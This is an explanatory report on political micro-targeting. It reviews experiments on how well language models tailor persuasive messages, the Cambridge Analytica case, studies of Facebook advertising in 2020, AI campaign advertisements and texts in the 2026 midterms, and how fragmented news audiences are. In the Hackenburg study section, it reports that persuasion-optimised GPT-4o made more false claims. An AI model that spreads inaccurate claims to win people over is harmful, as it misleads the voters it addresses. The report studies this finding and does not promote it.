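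The researchers also had a language model summarise each message's main argument in a sentence, then compared the summaries. Tailored and general messages were presented differently but made largely the same arguments. Argyle and colleagues wanted this because it let them vary the degree of tailoring while keeping the arguments constant. But it also limits what the experiments can establish, because if GPT-4 gives everyone much the same case in different words, there is little room for the effects to differ. A campaign that gave each group a substantively different reason might do better.

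In a more recent experiment, personalised texts from GPT-4 did not change attitudes measurably more than neutral texts did. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, assigned 835 Americans to read either neutral texts or texts personalised by one of four models, on ten issues such as whether to keep the penny. A much smaller model persuaded people better after the researchers had trained it on persuasive arguments. The results show that a fluent, personalised text can fail to persuade, but they do not measure what tailoring adds, because the experiment had no untailored version for comparison.

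### What an 81 per cent rise in odds means

The experiment people cite most often in favour of tailoring is Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues' *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), in which 900 Americans debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against either another participant or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

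GPT-4 with personal data raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2 per cent, compared with a human opponent who had no data. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so this does not mean that 81 per cent more people changed their minds. If 20 per cent of people would end a debate above some level of agreement, the odds are 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. An increase of 81.2 per cent takes them to 0.453, which corresponds to 31 per cent of people. Starting from 50 per cent, the same increase leads to 64.4 per cent, which the paper's abstract gives as the share of untied pairs in which GPT-4 with data was more persuasive.

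Both figures combine the effect of the personal data with the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than a human's, though this could have been chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so personal data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49 per cent. The evidence for this increase is much weaker than for the headline result. It comes from about 150 debates with data and 150 without, and its p-value of 0.04 is just below the conventional limit of 0.05. Human debaters who saw the same data did no better than those who didn't.

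Salvi and colleagues found no difference in writing style between GPT-4's debates with and without data on its opponent, and they suspect that it used the data to decide which points to raise. That choice would have been especially important because the researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. A debater who can make only a few arguments gains more from knowing which ones will appeal to the other person than a debater who has time to make them all.

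### Seventy-seven thousand conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger set of experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100, before and afterwards.

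The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. In the simplest, they gave the model the participant's initial rating and explanation of it. In the second, they trained models on past conversations, about half of which came with personal details such as age, party and political knowledge. In the third, a separate model used the participant's details to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. On average, personalisation made the conversations 0.43 points more persuasive (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method added more than one point in any experiment.

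Other changes to the models had larger effects:

| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Personalising the conversation | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computation to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness (open models) | 2.3 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

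The last two rows concern post-training, the further training and adjustment developers do after a model has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the researchers attribute the difference to post-training. Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness helped much less with commercial models, adding about 0.6 points.

The persuasive models all made many factual claims. The researchers estimate that each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion, so personalising a conversation had about the same effect as adding one or two claims. Telling the model to reframe the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, which is itself a kind of tailoring, worked less well than telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

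The additional claims were often wrong. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. It also made fewer accurate claims than the less persuasive August 2024 version. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes may run out of true ones. The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. In a separate test, a model told to invent facts made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

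Even the conversations without personal data were partly tailored, because the model replied to what the participant wrote. The 0.43 points therefore measure the added effect of having information about a person in advance, beyond what the participant reveals during the conversation. Those replies may account for some of the benefit of tailoring. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. However, Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for a six-turn conversation over a single message.

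### When money is at stake

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested persuasion with real money because changing a survey answer costs participants nothing. Each participant read a short social media post for each of six cancer charities, then divided a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the others. Some posts matched the reader's age, gender, political leaning and religiosity, some addressed everybody, and some were written for a different kind of reader.

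In the first study, with 658 participants, personalised posts raised no more money than general ones. In the second, with 642, they raised more, getting 13.7 per cent of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1 per cent for general posts and 11.0 per cent for mismatched ones. Both studies used the same GPT-4.5 posts but different human writers. The first study's writers were students and graduates in the behavioural sciences, while the second's were ordinary Americans who wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for the most effective posts. The change of writers might explain the new result, but the advantage of personalised posts did not differ clearly between those written by people and those written by GPT-4.5.

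Because the bonus was fixed, each cent given to one charity left a cent less for the others or for the participant. The second study therefore shows that a personalised appeal can win when shown alongside five others, but not that it raises more money in total. Participants' ratings also did not follow the same pattern as their donations. In the second study they rated GPT-4.5's personalised and general posts as equally persuasive, at 4.93 and 4.94 out of 7. Only its mismatched posts got a clearly lower rating, 4.55.

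Meguellati and colleagues found that a language model matched human experts at writing product advertisements tailored to personality. In a second study, the advertisements used general appeals, such as authority or scarcity, and 800 participants preferred the model's advertisements to human-written ones 59.1 per cent of the time. The studies differed in other ways, and neither compared tailored advertisements with general ones, but they give no sign that language models are especially good at tailoring.

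### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison message. In the tax example, matched messages average 5.5 points and mismatched messages average 2.5, so comparing the two would show a difference of 3 points, twice the true gain. Comparing with a random message can also mislead. With message C available, targeting averages 6.5 points and a random choice among the three messages averages 4.8, so targeting appears to add 1.7 points, although sending C to everyone would do just as well. The studies that used mismatched or random messages found mostly positive results, while tailoring did less well in most of those that used a strong general message.

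The quality of the data matters too, but more data has not reliably helped. Tappin and colleagues found that tailoring messages to one attribute worked as well as tailoring them to several, and Hackenburg and Margetts found that one worked as well as nine. In almost all the experiments with language models, participants had just described themselves to the researchers. Real campaigns usually have to infer some of this information and will get some of it wrong, so their gains from tailoring should be smaller unless they know something more useful than the researchers did.

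The most favourable result and one of the least favourable both came from conversations, so the difference between conversation and static text cannot by itself explain much of the variation in results. Reply length may matter more, since Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to a sentence or two. Chance may also contribute. The experiments by Argyle and colleagues could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 1.5 points, and would probably have missed a gain of 0.43. An experiment too small to detect the typical gain will usually find none, and will occasionally find one that is much too large.

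Finally, the studies measured clicks, purchases, donations, ratings and attitudes, and a message that improves one of these may not improve the others. A matched advertisement might get more clicks because it catches the eye, but be no better at changing readers' minds.

### How much of the persuasion claim holds up

Tailoring seems to make ordinary policy arguments slightly more persuasive, but it adds little compared with the effect of a good general message. The best estimate of the gain is the 0.43 points that Hackenburg and colleagues found, about a twentieth of the average effect of their conversations, because their experiments were by far the largest and covered hundreds of issues. Newer models may tailor better than those of 2025, but they probably also write better general messages, and the gain depends on the difference between their tailored and general messages. A campaign might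 still tailor its messages, since a language model makes this cheap, but it would usually gain more by improving the message that everyone gets.

The case for tailoring is stronger when messages are divisive. Suppose a frightening advertisement wins 8 points in one group and loses 6 in another of equal size, while a mild one wins 2 points in both. The frightening advertisement averages only 1 point, so a campaign that must send everyone the same message will choose the mild one and win 2. If it can send the frightening one to the first group and the mild one to the second, it wins 5 points on average, a gain of 3. Tufekci expected campaigns to use fear this way, and Hillygus and Shields found a similar use of wedge issues in direct mail. Most of the experiments with language models tested reasoned arguments for a single position instead. The Trump advertisements in Jacobs-Harukawa's experiment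 were closer to the divisive kind, and targeting them had a large effect on unaligned voters.

The experiments also paid participants and showed most of them the message directly. On a real platform, most people scroll past political advertisements, but more might stop for one that mentions their town or job. Tailoring could therefore be more valuable than these experiments suggest, even if the people who stop are no easier to convince.

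## How do campaigns target voters in practice, and with what effect?

Cambridge Analytica, the company that made micro-targeting notorious, belonged to a British group, SCL, which claimed in its marketing to have "over 5,000 data points per individual on 230 million adult Americans". The company sold predictions about voters' personalities and politics to campaigns, along with advertising based on those predictions. It filed for bankruptcy in 2018, amid a scandal over how it had obtained some of its data.

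### What Cambridge Analytica took and what it could do

That data came from Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic who ran a personality quiz app on Facebook. The app collected the Likes of the people who took the quiz and of their Facebook friends, unless the friends had blocked such sharing in their privacy settings. Kogan could then use the quiz results to estimate the friends' personalities from their Likes, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done with their volunteers.

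The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that almost half of the users of Kogan's app at first refused to share their profiles, even for a small fee. The app then assured them that it would not collect their names or other identifying details, but it collected the Facebook ID that leads to each user's profile. The FTC ruled 5–0 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived these users. The company had not contested the complaint.

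Byte Back's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019) reports the FTC's finding that the app collected data from 250,000 to 270,000 users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Facebook estimated that up to 87 million people worldwide were affected. Kogan's company supplied SCL with data on about 30 million registered American voters.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, went through 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents to reconstruct what the company had done with the data. In its final letter to Parliament, the ICO (2020) concluded that the figure of 5,000 data points may have been an exaggeration. The most detailed file it listed had about 3,000 data points on each of 100 million people, while the personality file had ten on each of 30 million.

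Much of the other data came from voter files and commercial brokers, and the analysts mostly used free, widely available software. Their models had some success with people whose data was used to build them, but the ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff also doubted the predictions and worried about their bosses' public statements on the company's influence.

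The ICO suspected that campaigns had used some of Kogan's data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not establish which data had gone into which part of a campaign. It found that the data could not have played a part in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data SCL received was about American voters. AggregateIQ, a Canadian firm that worked closely with SCL, did place advertisements for Vote Leave, using lookalike audiences that it built with Facebook's standard tools from data Vote Leave supplied.

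Neither regulator tried to measure whether Cambridge Analytica had changed any votes, because both were investigating the misuse of personal data. A large effect seems unlikely, since Likes predict most personality traits only roughly and tailoring has added little in most experiments. The company still took data from millions of people without their consent, which was an abuse whether or not its predictions were useful.

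### The advertisements people saw in 2020

The 2020 US election is a better guide to ordinary campaigning, when Meta gave academic researchers access to records of the advertisements that individual users saw. Meta staff took part in the study, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

Allcott and colleagues found that the average Facebook user in their comparison group saw 23 political advertisements a week in the last six weeks of the campaign. Half of the group saw about nine or fewer, while the top 1 per cent saw at least 175. List-targeted advertisements made up 62 per cent of the total and 90 per cent of those from organisations with financial ties to the presidential campaigns.

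Campaigns mostly used precise targeting to reach people who already agreed with them. Under a broad definition of presidential advertising, 92 per cent of the presidential advertisements that Democrats saw favoured their own side, compared with 66 per cent for Republicans. Of all the presidential advertisements, 46 per cent asked for donations, 26 per cent tried to persuade, 17 per cent asked for users' details and 5.5 per cent sold merchandise. Persuasion was the most common aim of advertisements that reached the other party's supporters.

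The typical targeted advertisement was therefore a request to a likely supporter for money, quite unlike Tufekci's example of a campaign picking out voters it can frighten. Most advertisers also did not target narrowly by sex. Advertisements with an audience between 40 and 60 per cent male accounted for 74 per cent of views, though about 15 per cent of political advertising went almost entirely to one sex.

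Independents saw fewer political advertisements than supporters of either party, and undecided voters saw fewer than decided voters. A campaign that wants donations has little reason to pay to reach either group.

### Targeting in other countries

American campaigns have unusually detailed voter files and a great deal of money, so they are a poor guide to campaigns elsewhere. *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, 2023) presents early results from Meta's records of how parties and candidates targeted advertisements in 113 national elections in 95 countries. In the median case, 80 per cent of the budget went on advertisements with at least one targeting criterion, such as age or region. The most common number of criteria was one. The table shows the median share of budgets spent on advertisements using each kind of criterion. An advertisement can use several kinds.

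| Criterion | Median share of budget |
|---|---|
| Location | 47% |
| Age, sex and other demographics | 32% |
| Custom audiences, such as uploaded lists, and people connected to the advertiser | 16% |
| Interests and behaviour | 15% |

Much of this is closer to broad segmentation than to micro-targeting. The published paper, also called *Who Does(n't) Target You?* (2024), covers 2.5 million advertisements and likewise finds that campaigns most often spend money on targeting by a single criterion. Advertisers combined several criteria more often in richer countries and under proportional representation. A later chapter on the same data, *Who Do Parties Target?*, contrasts these simple methods with the sophisticated ones people often assume in public debate.

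But more elaborate targeting was not rare. The European Parliament was then considering a rule against combining more than four categories of personal data, and Votta and colleagues calculated that it would have affected 37 per cent of spending in EU elections. They also found more micro-targeting in countries with stricter data protection laws. This may be because those countries are richer; the laws themselves are unlikely to have encouraged it.

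### Six weeks without political advertisements

Allcott and colleagues tested the advertisements' effects by removing them for some users. Their main analysis covers 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, who had agreed to take part and knew their feeds might change but not that the study was about advertising. From 24 September to 3 November 2020, Meta replaced every political advertisement with a non-political one for a randomly chosen group on each platform. Another group on Facebook lost only the list-targeted advertisements. This group still saw an average of ten political advertisements a week, but the number of presidential advertisements they saw fell from 4.7 a week to about one every two weeks.

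The researchers surveyed participants before and after, and matched them to official records of voting and donations. They chose nine main outcomes in advance, including knowledge of the election, polarisation, belief that the election was fair, turnout and vote. After adjusting for the number of tests, they found no detectable effect on any of them, on either platform or in either party.

For knowledge, polarisation, perceived fairness and political participation, the results rule out effects larger than 0.043 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to ahead of 51.7 per cent of it. By comparison, graduates scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on knowledge than other participants. Hostility between supporters of the two American parties has grown by about 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978, so the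 limit equals roughly two years of that growth.

The limits for turnout and vote need correcting. The paper gives the turnout limit as 0.0069 percentage points, which would mean the researchers could detect one extra voter among some 14,500 people, although they designed the experiment to detect a change of 1.5 percentage points. They recorded turnout as 0 or 1, so the figure is almost certainly a proportion, equal to 0.69 percentage points. Elsewhere in the paper, they convert 0.0049 to 0.49 percentage points in the same way.

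The limit for votes, 0.027, has the same problem and is also on an unusual scale. The researchers counted a vote for Donald Trump as 1, a vote for Joe Biden as −1 and anything else as 0. A change of 0.027 is therefore a shift of 2.7 points in the margin between the candidates, equivalent to 1.35 per cent of participants switching from Biden to Trump. An effect well below that could decide a close election, so the experiment is much more reassuring about polarisation than about votes.

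An average over everybody could also hide effects on votes. Each party's advertisements went mainly to its own supporters, so if they worked for both parties, the gains would partly cancel out. The researchers therefore also estimated each candidate's net gain among his own party's supporters, at 2 votes per hundred people (95 per cent confidence interval −0.2 to 4.2).

The advertisements may therefore have had no effect, or they may have been good value for money. The researchers estimate that each participant saw about $1.39 worth of presidential advertising for their own side, net of advertising for the other side. Television advertising has been estimated to win one vote for every $170. At that rate, $1.39 per person would win about eight votes per thousand people, too few for this experiment to detect. The researchers also found no significant increase in donations, but could not rule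 out that $1,000 of advertising brought in as much as $2,208.

### The stray result on Trump votes

One result, taken at face value, would mean that list-targeted advertisements had been helping Biden. Among people who lost only those advertisements, Trump's margin was 2.7 points better than in the comparison group.

If there were no real effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance in only about 0.7 per cent of experiments. But Allcott and colleagues ran 27 tests, covering nine outcomes in three comparisons. If the tests were independent and none of the effects were real, there would be about a 17 per cent chance of at least one result this strong. After correcting for the number of tests, the researchers did not count the result as significant.

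Other results also suggest that the apparent effect was a fluke. Removing all political advertisements, including the list-targeted ones, had no detectable effect on the vote. The apparent effect came from people who would have seen relatively few political advertisements anyway. People who lost only the list-targeted advertisements did not come to like Trump more or vote more Republican in state races.

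### Two groups in the same public

Allcott and colleagues observed only the last six weeks of a polarised presidential race, when most people had already chosen a side. Advertising might have more effect earlier in a race, or in a local election where voters know little about the candidates. The people who agreed to take part may also differ from those who ignored the invitation. Removing the list-targeted advertisements cut the total number of political advertisements by more than half, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of targeting.

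The experiment also could not detect harm to the public as a whole. Suppose a campaign falsely tells 50,000 pensioners that its opponent will cut their pensions, and they repeat it to friends and relatives, some of whom are in the group without political advertisements. Or suppose candidates stop explaining an unpopular policy on television because they can now mention it only to people who support it. People with and without political advertisements would then be equally ignorant of it, so comparing them would show no difference.

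Tufekci's argument is largely about harms like these. The experiment bears on the persuasion claim and on the fear that advertisements make individual viewers more hostile or worse informed. It did not measure whether people knew what campaigns were telling their neighbours, so it neither supports nor weakens the secrecy claim.

### Eight months of advertising against Trump

Acronym, a left-leaning American organisation, started advertising much earlier in the same election. From March 2020, it spent $8.9 million over eight months on online advertisements against Trump and for Biden in five closely contested states. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues compared 1.7 million voters whom Acronym had targeted with 288,000 whom it had left out at random. Facebook could match only about 60 per cent of the targeted voters to an account, and those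 people saw an average of 754 advertisements each.

The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout (an estimated fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12). But the campaign may have affected the two sides differently. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among voters a model rated as leaning towards Biden, and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point difference between the groups is only just statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners, taken alone, could easily be due to chance.

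About 40 per cent of the targeted voters probably saw none of the advertisements, so the effect on those who saw them would have been larger, perhaps 0.7 points for Biden leaners and 0.5 for Trump leaners. Even so, these effects are small for 754 advertisements. The records do not show how anyone voted, so Aggarwal and colleagues could not tell whether the Trump leaners who stayed at home had changed their minds about him or merely lost enthusiasm. Either would suit Acronym, and Eldar and Hidir's model predicts this result when a campaign advertises to the other side's supporters. The study also excluded voters over 55, because Acronym had not kept complete records of whom it targeted.

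### Finding the better advertisement

Campaigns can also gain by choosing better advertisements, regardless of who sees them. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran through the testing company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The experiments tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had the company's whole archive, so campaigns could not withhold unfavourable results.

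The table shows how far one viewing moved people's voting intentions, in percentage points. The last column gives the standard deviation of the advertisements' effects after removing variation due to chance.

| Elections | Average effect | Variation between advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| 2018, Congress and other offices | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 2020, Congress and other offices | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 |

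On average, the variation between advertisements is about half as large as their effect. In the 2020 races for Congress and other offices, a campaign that made five advertisements and could identify the best one perfectly would move viewers by about 1.8 points instead of 1.2, a relative gain of about 50 per cent from an advertisement that everyone can see. Real gains would be smaller, because test results are noisy and people in surveys have to watch the advertisement and answer questions straight afterwards.

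Campaigns could save the cost of testing if they knew in advance what makes an advertisement work. Hewitt and colleagues checked theories from academics and consultants, such as the idea that negative advertisements, testimonials or new facts persuade better. Almost nothing worked consistently across types of election. The one exception was that in 2020 "pushier" advertisements made viewers like the candidate more, though they did not consistently win more votes.

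The researchers simulated a Senate campaign that pays $15,000 to make an advertisement and $2.50 for each person in a test. With media budgets of between $500,000 and $5 million, the campaign did best when it spent 10 to 13 per cent on testing. A rich campaign gains more from testing than a poor one because it can show the winning advertisement to more people. Tufekci worried that online experiments would give campaigns more power, and she seems to have been right about this. However, the advantage does not depend on private messages or on a profile of each voter.

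### Who gets left out?

Good evidence supports the exclusion claim that campaigns neglect some people. Besides the gap for independents and undecided voters, Allcott and colleagues found that people who had voted in 2016 saw more political advertisements than people who had not. In the worldwide data, parties selected politics more often than any other interest. Votta and colleagues conclude that parties mainly address their core supporters and people who already follow politics, and that Howard's fear of "political redlining" therefore has some basis. Only 8.7 per cent of the median budget went on advertisements that explicitly excluded anyone, but a party that selects people interested in politics also leaves out everyone else.

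Acronym is a partial exception. It skipped voters with turnout scores below 20 or above 80 out of 100, but from July it concentrated on people who probably paid little attention to politics or had no degree. Targeting can therefore also help a campaign find people whom others neglect. Canvassers with paper lists also skipped houses where nobody voted, and none of these studies compares today's campaigns with earlier ones, so they cannot show that better data has made the neglect worse.

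Evidence that the neglect keeps people from voting is much weaker. Neither Allcott and colleagues nor Aggarwal and colleagues found that advertisements raised turnout on average, so not seeing them probably did not keep people at home. However, the findings of both experiments apply mainly to people whom campaigns had chosen to contact, and habitual non-voters might respond differently. A Facebook reminder did get some people to vote in 2010, and a visit from a canvasser may do more than an advertisement.

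Campaigns may be neglecting some of the people they could most easily persuade. Hewitt and colleagues found some evidence that advertisements are more persuasive to independents than to party supporters, yet independents saw the fewest advertisements on Facebook. This pattern makes sense for a campaign raising money, but it means people with no settled loyalty hear less from either side.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

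In the US midterm elections of November 2026, campaigns used AI on a large scale for the first time. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that spending to promote AI-generated advertisements was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 elections. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the advertisements. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, cites a finding that more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure that AI was used.

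Most of this money does not seem to have paid for messages written for individual voters. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October researchers at the Wesleyan Media Project had counted 220 advertisements made at least partly with AI, an average of more than $600,000 each. A campaign that wrote a separate advertisement for each voter would spend a few cents on each. The researchers could easily have missed advertisements that only a few people saw, so the count cannot rule out such a campaign. But most of the AI advertising they found was the kind that opponents and reporters can see and answer.

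AI text messages come closer to what Tufekci feared. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes software that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day, using campaign-approved material. It records what voters care about, and some of its messages are meant to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used it even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". He told CBS News that his campaign wanted people to feel listened to.

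If an AI text conversation costs almost nothing, a candidate with few volunteers can afford to text people who probably won't vote. They may not reply, and people who do reply to a campaign's texts are probably more interested in politics than those who delete them. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the industry divided between those who expect AI to transform campaign texting and those who think texts are annoying whoever writes them.

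The conversations also give campaigns new data. NPR reports that campaigns use the software to learn what each voter wants from politicians and shape later messages accordingly. In *Postmortem of AI ads*, Javaid (2026) expects the data that AI companies gathered during these elections to help aim future advertisements at very specific audiences.

Conversations between voters and a candidate's chatbot could correct one weakness of earlier micro-targeting. A model that predicts who cares about animal welfare may be wrong about two-thirds of the people it picks, but if a voter complains to the chatbot about the local slaughterhouse, the campaign doesn't have to guess. It would still need experiments, rather than a longer record of what she has said, to find out which message would persuade her.

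## Do people still meet the same news and issues?

Political advertisements are a small part of what people see online, and removing them from users' feeds in 2020 made little measurable difference. But the claim that personalised content fragments the public also covers news, videos and friends' posts, which software may choose separately for each user.

People worried about personalised news before social media existed. In 1995 Nicholas Negroponte of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote about the "Daily Me", a newspaper made for a single reader. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thought such a paper would harm democracy. Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *Ideological Segregation Online and Offline*, quote his 2001 warning that people were coming to "restrict themselves to their own points of view". Sunstein valued newspapers, broadcasters, streets and parks because people come across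 topics and opinions there that they had not looked for.

Ten years later, in *The Filter Bubble*, the internet activist Eli Pariser put more of the blame on software. A search engine or feed learns from a user's past clicks and shows her similar material. Unlike Sunstein's reader, who narrows her own news and could widen it again, she may not know that anything is missing.

### Sources, topics and facts

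Citizens can be divided by source (they get their news from different outlets), by topic (they care about different issues) or by belief (they disagree about facts, such as whether crime is rising). Surveys can measure disagreement about facts by asking different groups factual questions and comparing their answers.

Researchers can measure division by source by counting how many people use both outlets in a pair. If 40 per cent of people use one outlet and 20 per cent use another, 8 per cent would use both by chance. If clearly more than 8 per cent do, researchers say the two audiences overlap. They repeat this for every pair of outlets and report the share of pairs that overlap, called the density.

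This measure takes no account of anyone's politics. The isolation index does, and economists borrowed it from research on racial segregation. It compares how conservative the audiences are at the outlets that conservatives and liberals visit:

S = Σⱼ (Cⱼ/C × Cⱼ/Vⱼ) − Σⱼ (Lⱼ/L × Cⱼ/Vⱼ)

Here Cⱼ and Lⱼ are the numbers of visits to outlet j by conservatives and liberals, Vⱼ is their sum, and C and L are the totals for all outlets. Suppose a town has 100 conservatives, 100 liberals and two news sites, and each person visits one site. The Herald gets 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and the Courier gets 20 conservatives and 80 liberals. The average conservative then visits a site whose audience is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68 per cent conservative. For the average liberal, the figure is 32 per cent. The index is the difference, 36 points. It would be 0 if everyone used the same site and 100 if conservatives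 and liberals never used the same site.

To measure division by topic, a pollster can ask people which issue matters most to them. For each issue, take the smaller of the two groups' shares, then add these up. Suppose now that the Herald has only conservative readers and the Courier only liberal ones, but both papers report on the same town:

| Most important issue | Herald readers | Courier readers | Smaller share |
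|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital closure | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Crime | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Rents | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% |

The isolation index is at its maximum of 100, and nobody reads both papers. Yet the two groups' concerns overlap by 80 per cent, and a Herald reader and a Courier reader could argue about the hospital. The two groups might still disagree about the facts, for example if most Herald readers think the hospital loses money and most Courier readers think it doesn't.

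People can also share a source but follow different topics. If everyone in a second town used a single website, the index would be 0, even if conservatives read only its crime reports and liberals only its articles on rents. The two groups might then have no main concern in common. Habermas wanted citizens to pay attention to the same topics, so by his standard the second town is worse off than the first. Most research has measured division by source, because records of visits to outlets are much easier to get than records of what people read there.

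### Party newspapers, three networks and cable

The claim that people have lost a shared supply of news also depends on the period used for comparison. In the nineteenth century, most American newspapers openly supported a party, and parties helped to fund many of them through government printing contracts. Neighbours with different politics could easily take different papers. Nobody surveyed these papers' readers, so we can't calculate an isolation index for them. But editors received each other's papers by post and reprinted articles to attack them, so a loyal party supporter could know quite well what the other side was saying.

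The broadcast decades after the Second World War were unusual because most American viewers could choose between only three national networks, which showed similar news at about the same time. People who regret the loss of a shared public conversation often have this period in mind, though viewers could not reply and the networks decided what counted as news.

Cable television then brought many more channels, some with partisan news all day. It also gave people who found the news dull something else to watch. Fletcher and Nielsen's *Are News Audiences Increasingly Fragmented?* cites an estimate by Neuman that the average American household had 82 minutes of media content available for each minute of attention in 1960, and 884 in 2005. Cable and local choice had therefore weakened the broadcast public well before most people had a personalised feed.

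### The web in 2009

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested Sunstein's fear by calculating the isolation index for 119 American news and opinion sites in 2009. They used visitor counts from a panel of over a million people and a survey of about 12,000 of them on whether they were liberal or conservative. For other media and personal contacts, they used surveys from 2006 to 2008.

| Where people get news or meet each other | Isolation index |
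|---|---|
| Broadcast television news | 1.8 |
| Magazines | 2.9 |
| Cable television news | 3.3 |
| Local newspapers | 4.1 |
| News sites | 7.5 |
| National newspapers | 10.4 |
| Workplace | 16.8 |
| Family | 24.3 |
| Trusted friends | 30.3 |

A summary from the Benton Institute gives higher figures for magazines (4.7) and local newspapers (4.8). These would put magazines above cable television, but magazines and local newspapers would both remain below news sites. The web divided people more than most older media, but its index was far below 100. The average conservative used sites whose audience was 60.6 per cent conservative, compared with 53.1 per cent for the average liberal. Even visitors to the site of the conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh were more likely than the typical online news reader to have visited the *New York Times* site.

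People's circles of family and friends seem much more politically one-sided than news audiences, but the survey behind those figures asked how many acquaintances people were "pretty certain" were strongly liberal or strongly conservative. Leaving out moderates and the mildly partisan probably exaggerated the difference. People may also guess wrongly about friends who keep quiet about politics. The evidence that Americans live among people who vote as they do is better. *The relationship between offline partisan geographical segregation and online partisan segregation* (2025) draws on the records of 180 million voters and argues that critics of social media overlook how segregated life offline already is.

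Gentzkow and Shapiro thought the web would stay fairly mixed because reporting is expensive. A publisher pays for a story once, however many people read it, so large sites try to please a broad audience. Slanting every story for a small group would cost too much, they wrote, because no computer program could turn a story with a liberal slant into a conservative account of the same facts. A language model can now do this in seconds. Reporting the story still costs money, so their argument is weaker but still partly holds.

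### What a shared broadcaster does to the numbers

Fletcher and Nielsen compared audience overlap in six countries, using a 2016 survey about the 14 most popular news outlets in each. Audiences overlapped for 93 per cent of outlet pairs in Spain, 87 per cent in the United States, 56 per cent in Denmark and 44 per cent in Britain. The share of overlapping pairs was higher for online news than for print and television in all six countries, but the difference was statistically significant only in Germany. More choice had not split audiences into separate groups.

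But Britain and Denmark came last partly because so many people there shared a single source. About 78 per cent of people in each country used the national broadcaster every week (the BBC in Britain, DR in Denmark), and many of them used nothing else. The method counts this as fragmentation. If everyone in a country watched the BBC, the share who used both the BBC and the *Guardian* would be exactly what chance predicts, so the method would find no overlap between their audiences. A country where everyone watched the same evening news and one other programme could therefore score very badly. Low density is a worrying sign of division only where there is no outlet that nearly everyone uses.

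Fletcher, Cornia and Nielsen's *How polarized are online and offline news audiences?* compares the political make-up of news audiences in twelve countries. Audiences were most polarised in the United States, and in most of the countries they were more polarised online than offline. This can be true even if people use several outlets each, because they may still favour those that suit their politics.

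### Television divides more Americans than the web

An average can hide a minority who hear only one side. Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) looked for that minority in *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, using records of what tens of thousands of Americans watched and browsed each month from 2016 to 2019. They classed someone as partisan-segregated in any month when at least half of their news time went to sources on one side. On television, they counted Fox News as right-wing and CNN and MSNBC as left-wing.

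By this definition, television segregated about 17 per cent of American adults and the web about 4 per cent. The television figure depends a good deal on whether CNN counts as partisan. If it does not, and the threshold rises from half of news time to three-quarters, the figure falls to 8.6 per cent. On either definition, television segregated more people than the web, even though everyone who watches a channel sees the same thing.

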